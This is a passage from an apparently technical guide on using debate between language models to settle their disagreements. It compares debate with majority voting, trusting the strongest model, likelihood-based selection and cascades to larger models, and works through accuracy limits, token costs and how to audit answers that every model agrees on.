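| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, StrategyQA | 25% | 55% | 54% |
| LLaMA and Vicuna, e-CARE | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, e-CARE | 13% | 67% | 67% |
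| ChatGPT and GPT-4, PIQA | 18% | 76% | 90% |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT, e-CARE | 33% | 52% | 72% |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT, PIQA | 29% | 51% | 68% |

Debate between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 was clearly worthwhile on e-CARE and PIQA. Compared with always using ChatGPT's answer, it got about 47 more of the 367 disputed questions right on e-CARE, and about 71 more of the 377 on PIQA. On StrategyQA, it got three more right than always using Davinci-003's answer, out of more than 560 disputed questions.

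When one model was stronger than the other, debate was never more accurate than the stronger model alone. On e-CARE, debates between ChatGPT and GPT-4 did exactly as well as GPT-4 alone. On PIQA, their debates ended in the wrong answer on 46 questions that GPT-4 had right at the start. Debates between LLaMA and ChatGPT were little more accurate than a coin toss, although ChatGPT alone would have answered about 70% of the disputed questions correctly.

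How unequal is too unequal depends on the gap in accuracy relative to the number of disputes. With two options, siding with the better model is right in this share of disputes:

½ + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × share disputed)

If two models differ in accuracy by 2 points and dispute 20% of questions, the better one is right in 55% of disputes, so debate has plenty of room to improve on its answers. If they differ by 10 points, the better one is right in 75% of disputes. Two models whose debates reach the right answer 70% of the time should debate only if their difference in accuracy is less than 40% of the escalation rate.

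### Which model gives way

Xiong and colleagues also measured *dominance*, the share of disputes in which the other model conceded. ChatGPT's dominance over Davinci-003 was 54% on e-CARE and 53% on PIQA, so neither model won much more often than the other. Combining these figures with the accuracies shows that the model with the right answer won between 66% and 81% of the time. If which model conceded had nothing to do with which was right, about half of the debates would have ended with the right answer.

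GPT-4's dominance over ChatGPT was 92% on e-CARE and 89% on PIQA. By the same calculation, GPT-4 won about 94% of the e-CARE disputes in which it was right and 88% of those in which it was wrong. ChatGPT was right in a third of the e-CARE disputes, but only about one in eight of those correct answers became the final answer.

This calculation assumes that nearly every debate ended in a concession, which may not hold for PIQA. GPT-4 conceded at most about 35 disputes there, yet 46 of its right answers were lost in the debates. At least 11 must have been lost in some other way, perhaps in the vote held when the models failed to agree.

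A weak debater can do harm even when it argues poorly. LLaMA mostly repeated that its option was more plausible, but ChatGPT still gave in to it in 40% of their disputes on e-CARE and 32% on PIQA. GPT-4's accuracy on PIQA fell from 95.2% alone to 92.7% after debating ChatGPT, and to 86.0% after debating ChatGPT and Davinci-003, both weaker models. Three models of similar ability did better debating together than any of them did alone, but no better overall than ChatGPT and Davinci-003 had done as a pair.

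The speaking order mattered on one set. When Davinci-003 opened the debates instead of ChatGPT, accuracy on the disputed e-CARE questions fell from 68% to 61%, while on PIQA it barely changed. (One table in the paper prints a higher overall e-CARE score for the original order, 84.74%, but three others agree on 83.74%.)

Having GPT-4 judge the debates raised the average over the seven sets from 81.6% to 82.3%. On the disputed questions, it added about 1 point on e-CARE and 3 on PIQA. These gains are small for a model that scored 95% on PIQA by itself, probably because GPT-4 was prompted to decide only from the debate.

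### Why debate might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change a model's expected accuracy. Its main case is a group of identical models, so their disagreements come from sampling.

Their model of debate treats a language model's belief about a question as an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The language model answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. In each round, it reads five answers and adds one ball for each. If the models that gave those answers hold the same belief, three of the five will be right on average. The urn then holds 9 right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, five right answers would raise the share to 73% and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%, but the average over many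 debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

In general, let S be the number of balls, p the share for the right answer, n the number of answers read, and q the average chance that each of those answers is right:

expected new share = (S × p + n × q) / (S + n)

The result equals p whenever q equals p. This symmetry assumption means that a model's belief matches the average belief of the models it reads. The proof also assumes that every answer adds one ball, right or wrong. Under this assumption, the models count each other's answers, and a good argument persuades no more than a bad one.

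The same formula suggests why a strong model can become less accurate by debating a weak one. Suppose each model has ten balls, and the right answer holds 90% of the strong model's balls and 50% of the weak model's. After each model reads one answer from the other, the strong model's expected share falls to 86% and the weak model's rises to 54%. The average stays at 70%. Choi and colleagues extend their proof to a similar collective measure for groups of unequal models.

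In the 2023 debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003, right arguments won much more often than wrong ones. In the debates between LLaMA and ChatGPT, however, LLaMA offered hardly any arguments, and about half the debates ended with the correct answer. Whether debate helps therefore depends largely on whether the models can tell a good argument from a bad one.

Several replies to the proof drop one of its assumptions. Yoa and colleagues cite a competing theory by Hu, Tan and colleagues, in which each response is evidence about an underlying idea. If at least one first answer fits the correct idea better than any other idea, reading it makes the other models more likely to be right. But a correct minority answer helps only if the models recognize its quality, and the urn model gives it no more weight than any other answer. The theory's basic result also only compares debates that contain such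 an answer with debates that don't. It doesn't show that debate improves on the first answers, and showing that debate beats a majority vote requires further conditions.

Yoa and colleagues also point out that unequal roles break the symmetry. In LASE, their system from the previous section, helpers advise a lead model but do not revise their own answers in response to one another, so the proof no longer applies. This does not guarantee an improvement, because in the urn model better-informed helpers would raise the leader's accuracy and worse-informed ones would lower it.

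Two other papers describe ways to give right answers more influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the model's confidence, which tends to raise the right answer's share if confident answers are more often right. Suppose a model with the original urn reads three right answers, each worth 1.2 balls, and two wrong ones worth one ball each. Its share for the right answer rises from 60% to about 62%. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticize the arguments they read, which has the same effect if the criticism favours right answers.

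Choi and colleagues also tested debate on seven question sets, with five copies of one small model debating every question:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting was more accurate than debate on average, but Qwen's two-round debates beat the vote by 2.7 points on commonsense questions and by 1.1 on medical questions. Debate's largest loss was in arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. The proof alone does not explain a loss of that size, since it implies no change in a model's average accuracy. One possible reason is that debate makes the models' answers more alike, so a vote taken afterwards cancels out fewer mistakes.

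Choi and colleagues then stopped any copy that had given a right answer from changing it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%, so copies had been lowering the average by abandoning right answers. The rule requires an answer key. A practical substitute let a copy keep its answer if it matched the majority, but this reached only 75%, still below a simple vote.

### Later experiments

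Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three models, either copies of one model or a mix, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions from each set and repeating the test five times.

On CommonsenseQA (the CSQA set from the 2023 debates), accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. Several of the smaller drops are within the margin of error, but a drop in every group is unlikely to be chance. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 5.6 on MMLU, and from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 4.4 on the mathematics set GSM8K. The group with one copy of each model lost 1.2 points on CommonsenseQA but gained 5.6 on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K.

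Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with them. Telling them they would earn a reward only for correct answers did not help. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also describes pressure from the majority. In its logic puzzles, models that started in a correct majority almost always stayed right, while models in a wrong minority were slow to correct themselves.

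These results are weaker evidence against selective debate than they seem, because Wynn and colleagues had the models debate every question, and some of the losses may have come from questions on which all three models had agreed. Debate also helped little on CommonsenseQA in 2023, when ChatGPT and Davinci-003 scored only 0.2 points higher by debating than the better model did alone. The dataset's questions often have several plausible options, which may make it easier for models to be persuaded of a wrong answer.

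A larger study used a stricter comparison. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* covers 23 small open-weight models. Three copies of a model that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so the study compares them with the majority of nine independent answers from the same model:

| Question set | One answer | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
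| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer but not a vote among nine answers. Debate and voting used the same number of written answers, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, so comparing them at the same number of tokens would favour voting even more.

Mixed teams gave a similar result. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% when they debated, compared with 89.4% when each model gave three independent answers and the team took a vote. Mixed teams were better at correcting themselves during debate, overturning 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This supports using different models in a debate. But the extra corrections did not make debate better than voting, because nine independent votes also correct many mistakes that three votes would miss.

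Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and more rounds added nothing. A single exchange is therefore a good starting point for a user who wants a debate. Short debates also avoid a technical failure. For five of the models, transcripts grew so long that they left no room for an answer, and the scoring program marked the empty replies as wrong. Before this error was corrected, debate scored almost 2 points lower than voting.

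*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that debate works better between models of similar ability. Pairs of different models had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and rewarded finding mistakes more than avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3, while the pair scored 82.1 in a debate aimed at consensus. When GPT-4o mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small instead, the pair scored 76.9, lower than GPT-4o mini's score alone.

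Chen and colleagues improved on this by changing the models' instructions. The models debate only if their first answers differ. Each quotes evidence, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and accepts the other's correct points, and then a judge decides. GPT-4o mini and Llama scored 83.5 with this method. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small scored 79.4, still below GPT-4o mini alone. When each model had to defend an assigned side, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored only 62.1, because the debaters misrepresented the evidence and overstated their case. Better instructions can make debate more useful, but they did not make up for a much weaker partner.

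### Other ways to settle a dispute

With three or more models of similar ability, a majority vote is the natural default because it needs no further computation. If the vote is close, it is sensible to collect more independent answers before trying debate. Voting works badly when the models share misconceptions or when weak models outnumber a strong one.

The majority can often be wrong even after debate. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They still split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of those cases. On CommonsenseQA, the dissenter was right in 47% of the two-to-one splits.

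Asking another model to correct these answers can make them less accurate. GPT-4o read the debates and overruled the majority 164 times, correctly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94. GPT-4 had improved the results as a judge in the 2023 debates, but it was stronger than the models it judged. He et al. did better with a small classifier that used signs such as how far the models endorsed each side's reasoning. It made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, raising accuracy by 1.7 points. They chose its thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

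**Trusting the best model.** This is preferable when one model is clearly more accurate on the subject, as GPT-4 was on PIQA. It costs nothing extra, but the user needs to test the models on questions with known answers to find out which is best. If the user would side with the same model in every dispute, the other models' answers serve only as a warning, and there is no point in paying for a debate that the best model will nearly always win.

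**Choosing the likeliest answer.** Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, settle disputes by having every model score every response. A model does not write anything new for this. It reads a response and calculates how probable it would have found each token. With N models, the score of a response is:

score = (1/N) × sum over the models of (average log-probability per token)

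The response with the highest score wins. Averaging over all the models prevents a model that is always confident from winning every dispute, and averaging over tokens prevents long responses from losing just because of their length.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on three different models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using it only when there was no clear majority. The average accuracy over six MMLU subjects was:

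| Method | Tie broken at random | Likeliest response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| After debate | 55.6% | 58.0% |

These averages are calculated from the individual subject scores; three of the four averages printed in the paper are about a point higher. Choosing the likeliest response without a debate did slightly better than debating and breaking ties at random. It is a good choice when every model gives a different answer and the models are open-weight, so their probabilities are available. Many commercial models do not let users calculate the probability of a given text. The method can also favour a popular misconception, because models may assign a higher probability to a familiar error than to an unusual truth. Its advantage shrinks when there are many samples, because more questions then have a majority answer.

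Asking a person with the right expertise is better than relying on a debate between models when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the models may share the same blind spot. In the error-detection tests of Chen and colleagues, people averaged 89.4 on the three tasks, compared with 86.3 for the best pair of models in the main test. A person can also recognize that a question is ambiguous or that none of the options is right, whereas the 2023 prompt stated that one option must be more plausible. Showing the person the models' first arguments may save time, but the person should answer before seeing which option the debate favoured, because they may otherwise be persuaded in the same way as the models.

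Debate makes sense when the models have similar ability but different knowledge, an argument can expose a mistake, and a trial has shown that debate works better than collecting more votes.

### Agreement after a debate

Agreement after a debate is much weaker evidence than agreement before it, when each model has reached its answer without seeing the other's work. After a debate, the models may agree only because one persuaded the other. On e-CARE, answers on which ChatGPT and Davinci-003 agreed from the start were right 87% of the time, but answers to the questions they debated were right only 68% of the time. Almost all of those debates ended in agreement, so the final answers alone would not show whether the models had agreed from the start.

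A concession is evidence for the winning model's answer only if it is more likely when that answer is right. GPT-4 won its e-CARE disputes with ChatGPT almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The odds that GPT-4 was right were about 2.1 to 1 before a debate and about 2.2 to 1 after ChatGPT conceded. Counting the concession as a second vote for GPT-4's answer would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence for that answer.

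The debates that He and colleagues ran with three models show the same problem. On WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about what a pronoun refers to, their figures imply that unanimous answers after debate were right 84% of the time, while majority answers were right 86% of the time when the models were still split two to one. Unanimous answers therefore showed no sign of being more reliable, though the difference is too small to conclude that they were less reliable.

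A model that concedes may not have discarded its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activity of models that gave in to a unanimous majority and finds that they still represented the premise behind their first answer. Users should therefore record the first answers and label any answer that came from a debate. The best estimate of a debated answer's reliability is how often debates on similar questions reached the correct answer in a trial, whether or not the models finished in agreement.

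## Working out the accuracy and the cost

The accuracy of the whole procedure depends on how often agreed answers are right, how often debates end with the right answer, and how many questions fall into each group:

accuracy = (share agreed × accuracy on agreed answers) + (share disputed × accuracy after debate)

Xiong and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Davinci-003 in 2023. The two models agreed on 82.7% of the e-CARE questions and disagreed on 17.3%. Their agreed answers were right 87.0% of the time and their debated answers 68.1%. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.827 × 87.0% + 0.173 × 68.1%, or 83.7%. Because the models disagreed on so few questions, making the debates 10 points more accurate would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.7 points.

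### The highest accuracy that debate can reach

No debate can repair an answer that never goes to debate. Even if every debate ended with the right answer, the false agreements would remain:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − rate of false agreement

On e-CARE, the two models gave the same wrong answer to 10.7% of the questions, so debating only their disagreements could reach at most 89.3% accuracy. ChatGPT alone scored 81.5%, and debate added 2.2 points out of a possible 7.7. GPT-4 alone scored 86.0%. To match it, the two weaker models would have needed to settle 81% of their disagreements correctly. The maximum accuracy is the same if a stronger model or a person settles the disagreements instead.

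A larger panel has a higher ceiling but sends more questions to debate. The next table returns to the earlier example of models that are 80% accurate and share many of their mistakes:

| Panel | Disputed | Ceiling | Accuracy if 60% of debates end correctly | Accuracy if 75% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 21% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| 3 models | 29% | 96.2% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 models | 34% | 97.7% | 84.2% | 89.2% |

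Larger panels raise the maximum possible accuracy, but the actual gain depends on how often debates end correctly. If only 60% do, the larger panels cost more and improve accuracy very little.

Chen derives a related limit for methods that always return one of the models' own answers, such as a majority vote or a program that picks which model to trust. Their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This share is at least as large as the rate of false agreement, because it also includes questions on which the models give different wrong answers. A debate can sometimes answer those questions correctly by reaching an answer that no model started with, so its accuracy can exceed Chen's limit. When questions have only two options, the two limits are identical.

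| Question set | Models | Best single model | Every model wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0 of 130 questions | 100% |

Any such method could add at most the gap between the best model and the limit, which is 10 to 15 points here. This gap is hard to close. On an easier mix of questions, where the gap for 15 models was 4.4 points, Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and the best gained half a point. GPT-5 mini, which received a description of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time. A panel might do better because it also has the models' answers, while these programs saw only the question.

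Chen also uses the limit as a cheap test before building anything. On MATH-500, the true share of problems that every model fails is unlikely to be below 3.0%, so no method of choosing among the models' answers is likely to beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. A user who plans to have models debate disputed questions can run the same test by counting false agreements instead of problems that every model fails. If the largest plausible gain would not justify the cost of the panel, the user does not need to build it.

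### The cost formula

The user pays for first answers on every question and for debates only on the disputed ones:

cost per question = (number of models × cost of one first answer) + (escalation rate × cost of one debate)

In the earlier example at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, two first answers cost about 2.6 cents and a six-turn debate about 14.2 cents. With the e-CARE escalation rate of 17.3%, the average question costs 5.0 cents, compared with 16.7 cents when every question goes to debate. The saving is the cost of the debates that the user skips:

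saving per question = (1 − escalation rate) × cost of one debate

Here it is 11.7 cents, or 70% of the bill. It could never exceed 85%, because the first answers make up the rest.

Always debating may be the wrong comparison, though, because the user could also ask one stronger model and skip the panel altogether. The panel is cheaper only if:

escalation rate < (cost of one answer from the stronger model − cost of the first answers) / cost of one debate

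With the lengths in the example, a debate costs about 11 times as much as one answer from the same model. The highest escalation rate at which a panel of two still saves money then depends on how cheap its models are. The last column applies when disputed questions go to the stronger model instead of a debate:

| Price of a panel model, relative to the stronger model | Highest rate with debate | Highest rate when the stronger model settles disputes |
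|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | Any rate | 90% |
| 1/10 | 72% | 80% |
| 1/5 | 27% | 60% |
| 1/3 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/2 | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |

In the table, all the models are assumed to write equally long answers. A cheap model that reasons at length can cost more per question than you would expect from its price per token, so comparing actual bills is safer. A panel that is cheaper than the stronger model may also be less accurate.

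*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) contains an example on each side of the break-even point, both from systems in which a single model answers first and passes on the decisions it is least confident about. Kev-9B passed on 56% of its decisions to a larger hosted model. The combination cost 8% more than using the hosted model for everything and was no more accurate. Subtracting 56% from 108% suggests that the first step cost about half as much as the hosted model. Another small model, this-that-model-1.0, passed on 30% of its decisions about what a user's request meant. That combination matched the larger model's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of the cost, so by the same subtraction its first step cost about 7% as much as the larger model.

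Savings can also differ between developers' models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports on a similar system for scoring educational assessments. Compared with always using the large model, the system saved 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models.

### Why reading costs so much

Because each turn of a debate is a separate request, the user pays again for the question and everything written so far. Suppose the question has q tokens and each argument has a tokens. Two models that begin with one argument each and then debate for T turns will read:

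input tokens = T × q + a × T × (T + 3) / 2

The debaters write only T × a tokens. The transcript term in the formula grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so short debates are much cheaper. With a 100-token question and 300-token arguments, two turns cost 3.8 cents at Fable's prices and six turns cost 14.2 cents. Long questions also raise the cost. With a 2,000-token document attached to the question, the six-turn debate costs about 24 cents.

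More debaters also mean more reading. If every model reads the latest message from each of the others, a round involves 2 readings with two models, 6 with three and 20 with five. Yoa and colleagues describe this as growing with the square of the number of models. In HCP-MAD, Liu and colleagues' system, debates among more than two models used many more tokens than debates between two and were about as accurate. In the 23-model comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, models read roughly ten times as many tokens in debates as in votes with the same number of written answers.

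### The bill for 10,000 questions a day

Hu and colleagues estimate the daily cost of their experiment with repeated samples of Llama 3.1 8B. In March 2026, Amazon charged 22 cents per million tokens for this model, for both input and output. Each MuSiQue question came with passages of about 2,000 tokens, which the model had to read again on every call:

| Method | Calls per question | Tokens read per day | Tokens written per day | Cost per day |
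|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 20 million | 0.09 million | $4.42 |
| Three votes | 3 | 60 million | 0.26 million | $13.26 |
| Always debating | 7 | 140 million | 5.18 million | $31.94 |

Reading accounts for 96% of the cost of debating. The estimate leaves out the debate transcript, but that is short compared with the passages.

The rule that worked best in this experiment sent a question to debate only if all three votes differed, which happened on about 25% of questions. The debate did not reuse the votes, so the user pays for three votes on every question and seven more calls on a quarter of them:

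$13.26 + 0.25 × $31.94 = $21.24

Hu and colleagues give a cost of $16.19, which seems too low. Their figure of 1.6 million written tokens fits an escalation rate of 25%. But they count 72 million tokens read, enough for only 3.6 calls per question. At that escalation rate, the rule makes 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.75 calls per question, which comes to 95 million tokens read.

Combining the corrected cost with the accuracies from the experiment gives:

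| Questions sent to debate | Cost per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, one answer only | $4.42 | 39.7% |
| None, three votes | $13.26 | 40.3% |
| A random 25% | $21.24 | 41.2% (expected) |
| The 25% with three different votes | $21.24 | 45.0% |
| The 58% with any disagreement | $31.79 | 44.0% |
| All | $31.94 | 43.7% |

Debating only the questions on which the votes differ saves just 15 cents a day compared with debating every question. Because the debates start from scratch, voting first saves money only if fewer than about 58% of questions go to debate. Ministral's votes differed on 67% of questions, so with the same token counts and prices, debating all of those would cost more than skipping the vote and debating every question.

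The rule that escalates 25% of questions gives about 470 more right answers a day than three votes for an extra $8, or 1.7 cents per additional right answer. It gives about 530 more than a single answer for an extra $17, or 3.2 cents each. Both costs per answer are rough because the experiment had only 300 questions.

Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which would change these figures. If rereading the passages cost a tenth of the normal price, the rule would cost about $6.40 a day and debating every question would cost about $8.20. Both bills would be much smaller, but selecting questions would save 22% instead of 33%.

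### Sending disputed questions to a larger model

A larger model can settle disagreements without a debate. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, arrange different models in tiers, from cheap to expensive. The procedure is:

1. All the models in the cheapest tier answer the question.
2. If the share of votes for the most popular answer is above a threshold, the system returns that answer.
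3. Otherwise the next tier answers, and the system applies the same test.
4. The last tier's answer is final.

The cost depends on the number of small models k, their price γ relative to the large model, and how far they can run at the same time. Kolawole and colleagues describe the last of these with a number ρ, which is 0 if the models run one after another and 1 if running them together costs no more than running one. For two tiers, with a single large model in the second:

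average cost = (k^(1 − ρ) × γ + escalation rate) × cost of the large model

This formula appears in the paper with k^ρ, but the paper's definition of ρ requires k^(1 − ρ). If three small models each cost a fiftieth as much as the large model and the escalation rate is 30%, the average cost is 36% of the large model's when the small models run in sequence and 32% when they run fully in parallel. If each small model costs a fifth as much as the large one, the average cost rises to 90% in sequence and 50% in parallel.

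Running models in parallel saves time, and it can save money on hardware that would otherwise stand idle, but it does not reduce the bill when users pay by the token. Kolawole and colleagues nevertheless set ρ to 1 when they discuss such models. In September 2024, their three small models cost $0.10, $0.18 and $0.30 per million tokens, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, cost $5.00. Asking all three small models therefore cost $0.58, about a ninth of the large model's price rather than the twenty-fifth that the paper uses.

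The method is meant to replace a large model without losing accuracy, so Kolawole and colleagues define a *safe deferral rule* as one that accepts a wrong answer from the small models on at most a chosen fraction, ε, of all questions. The cascade's error rate can then exceed the large model's by at most ε, because every escalated question gets the large model's answer. The cascade can be more accurate than the large model if the small models do better on the questions that aren't escalated.

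The tolerance, ε, limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions. If ε is 5% and the system accepts half of the small models' answers, up to 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong, although the paper's appendix describes them as right with probability 1 − ε. A voting threshold that meets the tolerance may also not exist. On e-CARE, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 gave the same wrong answer to 10.7% of the questions, so the system could have met a 5% tolerance only by escalating every question.

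Kolawole and colleagues set the threshold with about 100 labelled examples, which is enough for a rough choice but not for a strict guarantee. Even if none of the 100 examples is both accepted and wrong, the true share of such cases could still be about 3%.

The best-known result is a 2- to 25-fold reduction in the average price per request. It compares agreement-based cascading with three other systems that also try cheap models first, and not with using the largest model for everything:

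- FrugalGPT trains a small program to score each answer and decide whether to accept it.
- AutoMix has the model check its own answer eight times, which adds to the cost of every question.
- MoT LLM Cascade samples one weak model repeatedly and accepts its answer if the samples are consistent.

The tests covered school mathematics, questions about conversations, legal statements and news headlines. Agreement-based cascading was about as accurate as the other systems. The prices don't include the cost of training FrugalGPT and AutoMix, which would widen the price gap between them and agreement-based cascading. However, the prices are two years old.

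The savings on rented hardware look overstated. On SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions, the small models settled 71% of the questions, and Kolawole and colleagues report a cost of $0.59 an hour, compared with $0.80 for the best single model. The $0.59 seems to include only the cost of the tier that settled each question, but the other 29% went through the small models too. Counting the small models' $0.50 an hour for every question gives $0.50 + 0.29 × $0.80, or $0.73, which reduces the saving from 26% to 9%.

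Liu tested a version that asks more models of similar size instead of a larger one. Two different models answer first, and two more join only if the first two disagree. This matched the accuracy of the full four-model vote on both MATH-500 (95.6%, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem) and the 2024 AIME (70.0%, with 3.2 calls). Repeated samples from one model scored 36.7% on AIME at a similar cost. There were only 30 AIME problems, but a 33-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two more independent answers cost far less than a six-turn debate, so a debate should have to outperform this method to justify its higher cost.

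### What a fair test compares

A procedure can look successful because its competitor was weak or had less to spend. A fair test runs five alternatives on the same questions:

- The best single model, which the user should identify on separate questions. Choosing it on the test questions makes it look better than it is. On e-CARE in 2023, GPT-4 alone beat the debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003.
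- A majority vote over the panel's first answers. The user has already paid for these, so debate deserves credit only for what it adds to the vote.
- Repeated sampling with a matched budget, in which one model answers as many times as the same money allows. The budget has to include input tokens. In the Llama experiment, $21.24 would have paid for nearly five answers to every question, but Hu and colleagues tested only three votes, so a larger vote might have done as well as their rule.
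- Debating every question, to find out how much accuracy the selection costs or gains.
- Random escalation at the same rate, to find out whether disagreement picks better questions than chance.

A user who has debated every question can calculate the expected accuracy of random escalation without another experiment. It is the vote's accuracy plus the escalation rate times the average gain from debate. Escalating only three-way disagreements beat random escalation by 3.8 points for Llama and 2.3 points for Ministral. But when Ministral debated every disputed question, it beat random escalation by only 0.3 points, so simple disagreement was barely useful for choosing questions.

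Chen ran the same comparison with a larger model in place of a debate. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the question went to Claude Opus 4.8 if the consistency of those answers fell below a threshold. On questions Chen had not used to set the threshold, this method was 11.4 points more accurate than sending the same number of questions to Opus at random. Chen then added noise to the consistency scores until they hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the advantage fell to about one point.

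Small tests are too imprecise for most of these comparisons. If exactly one of two methods is correct on 10% of the questions, a test of 1,000 questions measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. With 200 questions, the margin is more than 4 points, which is larger than many gains reported in studies of selective debate.

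## Checking the answers on which every model agrees

A filter that escalates only disputed questions misses wrong answers on which every model agrees, and these can mislead the people who receive them. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors were trained in using AI and free to ignore the model.

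*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that one model repeats in every sample, and tests for it with 15 random samples and one answer at temperature zero. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), detectors that rely on consistency do worse than chance on such errors. These errors all get the highest possible consistency score, while some right answers score lower because the model gave a different answer once or twice. A detector that treats inconsistency as a sign of error will therefore rate those right answers as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors.

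### Labelling a random sample

The simplest check is to draw some agreed answers at random, ask an expert to answer the same questions, and count the errors. If 10 of 200 agreed answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%. If the models agree on 80% of all questions, they agree on a wrong answer for about 4% of all questions, with a plausible range of 2% to 7%.

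A sample of this size will reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. For the whole interval to lie below 5%, the expert could find at most three errors in 200. If the expert found none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5% (roughly three divided by the sample size). Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labels. The user also needs a new sample whenever the models or the questions change, and small samples can miss a change in the error rate. If one sample of 200 has an error rate of 5% and the next has 10%, the difference could still be due to chance.

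The expert should answer without seeing the panel's choice. An expert who errs on 2% of questions will make about four correct answers in 200 look wrong, which matters if there are only ten apparent errors. The grading program can also mark correct answers wrong, as happened with two of the six apparent errors that Liu examined on GPQA.

Rechecking only the apparent errors can only lower the error count, because nobody then looks for errors among the answers that matched the expert's. Medical researchers use a similar practice, called discrepancy analysis, in which a further test decides the result when a new test and an imperfect older one disagree about a patient. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this practice is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the answers that matched.

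The same bias appears if a user treats the panel's final answers as an answer key. In the earlier example, two models are each 80% accurate and share many of their mistakes. They agree on 79.2% of questions, and each is right on another 8% where the other is wrong. Even if an expert settles every dispute correctly, each model will score 87% against the key, because the wrong answers they agree on are counted as right.

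If the labelled sample includes disputed questions, the user can also apply Liu's formula for predicting false agreement. On the 198 GPQA questions, direct counting gave a rate of 3.0%, with a 90% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The formula gave 3.1%, with an interval of 2.5% to 3.8%. Liu concludes that a few hundred labelled problems are enough. But the narrower interval is trustworthy only if the formula fits, and on OlympiadBench the formula predicted 2.2% when the true rate was 4.0%.

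### Asking the models again

Repeating a question with the options shuffled can't expose a wrong answer that a model gives every time. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* describes a test in which twelve models were given each question eight times. Each model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12% and 27% of the questions.

Reasoning before answering may reduce a model's errors, but it can make the remaining ones harder to notice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in otherwise identical models and collected 74,944 samples over five question sets. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on. Confidence was also an unreliable substitute for disagreement, because the probability a model gave its answer could predict a right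 answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. Different models can also be confident about the same mistake, as Ding found when comparing GPT-4.1 with the Claude models.

A model could also grade the agreed answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* describes an earlier study of 160 business and finance questions written by professionals. Without a reference answer, the model judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the panel will probably mark that answer correct.

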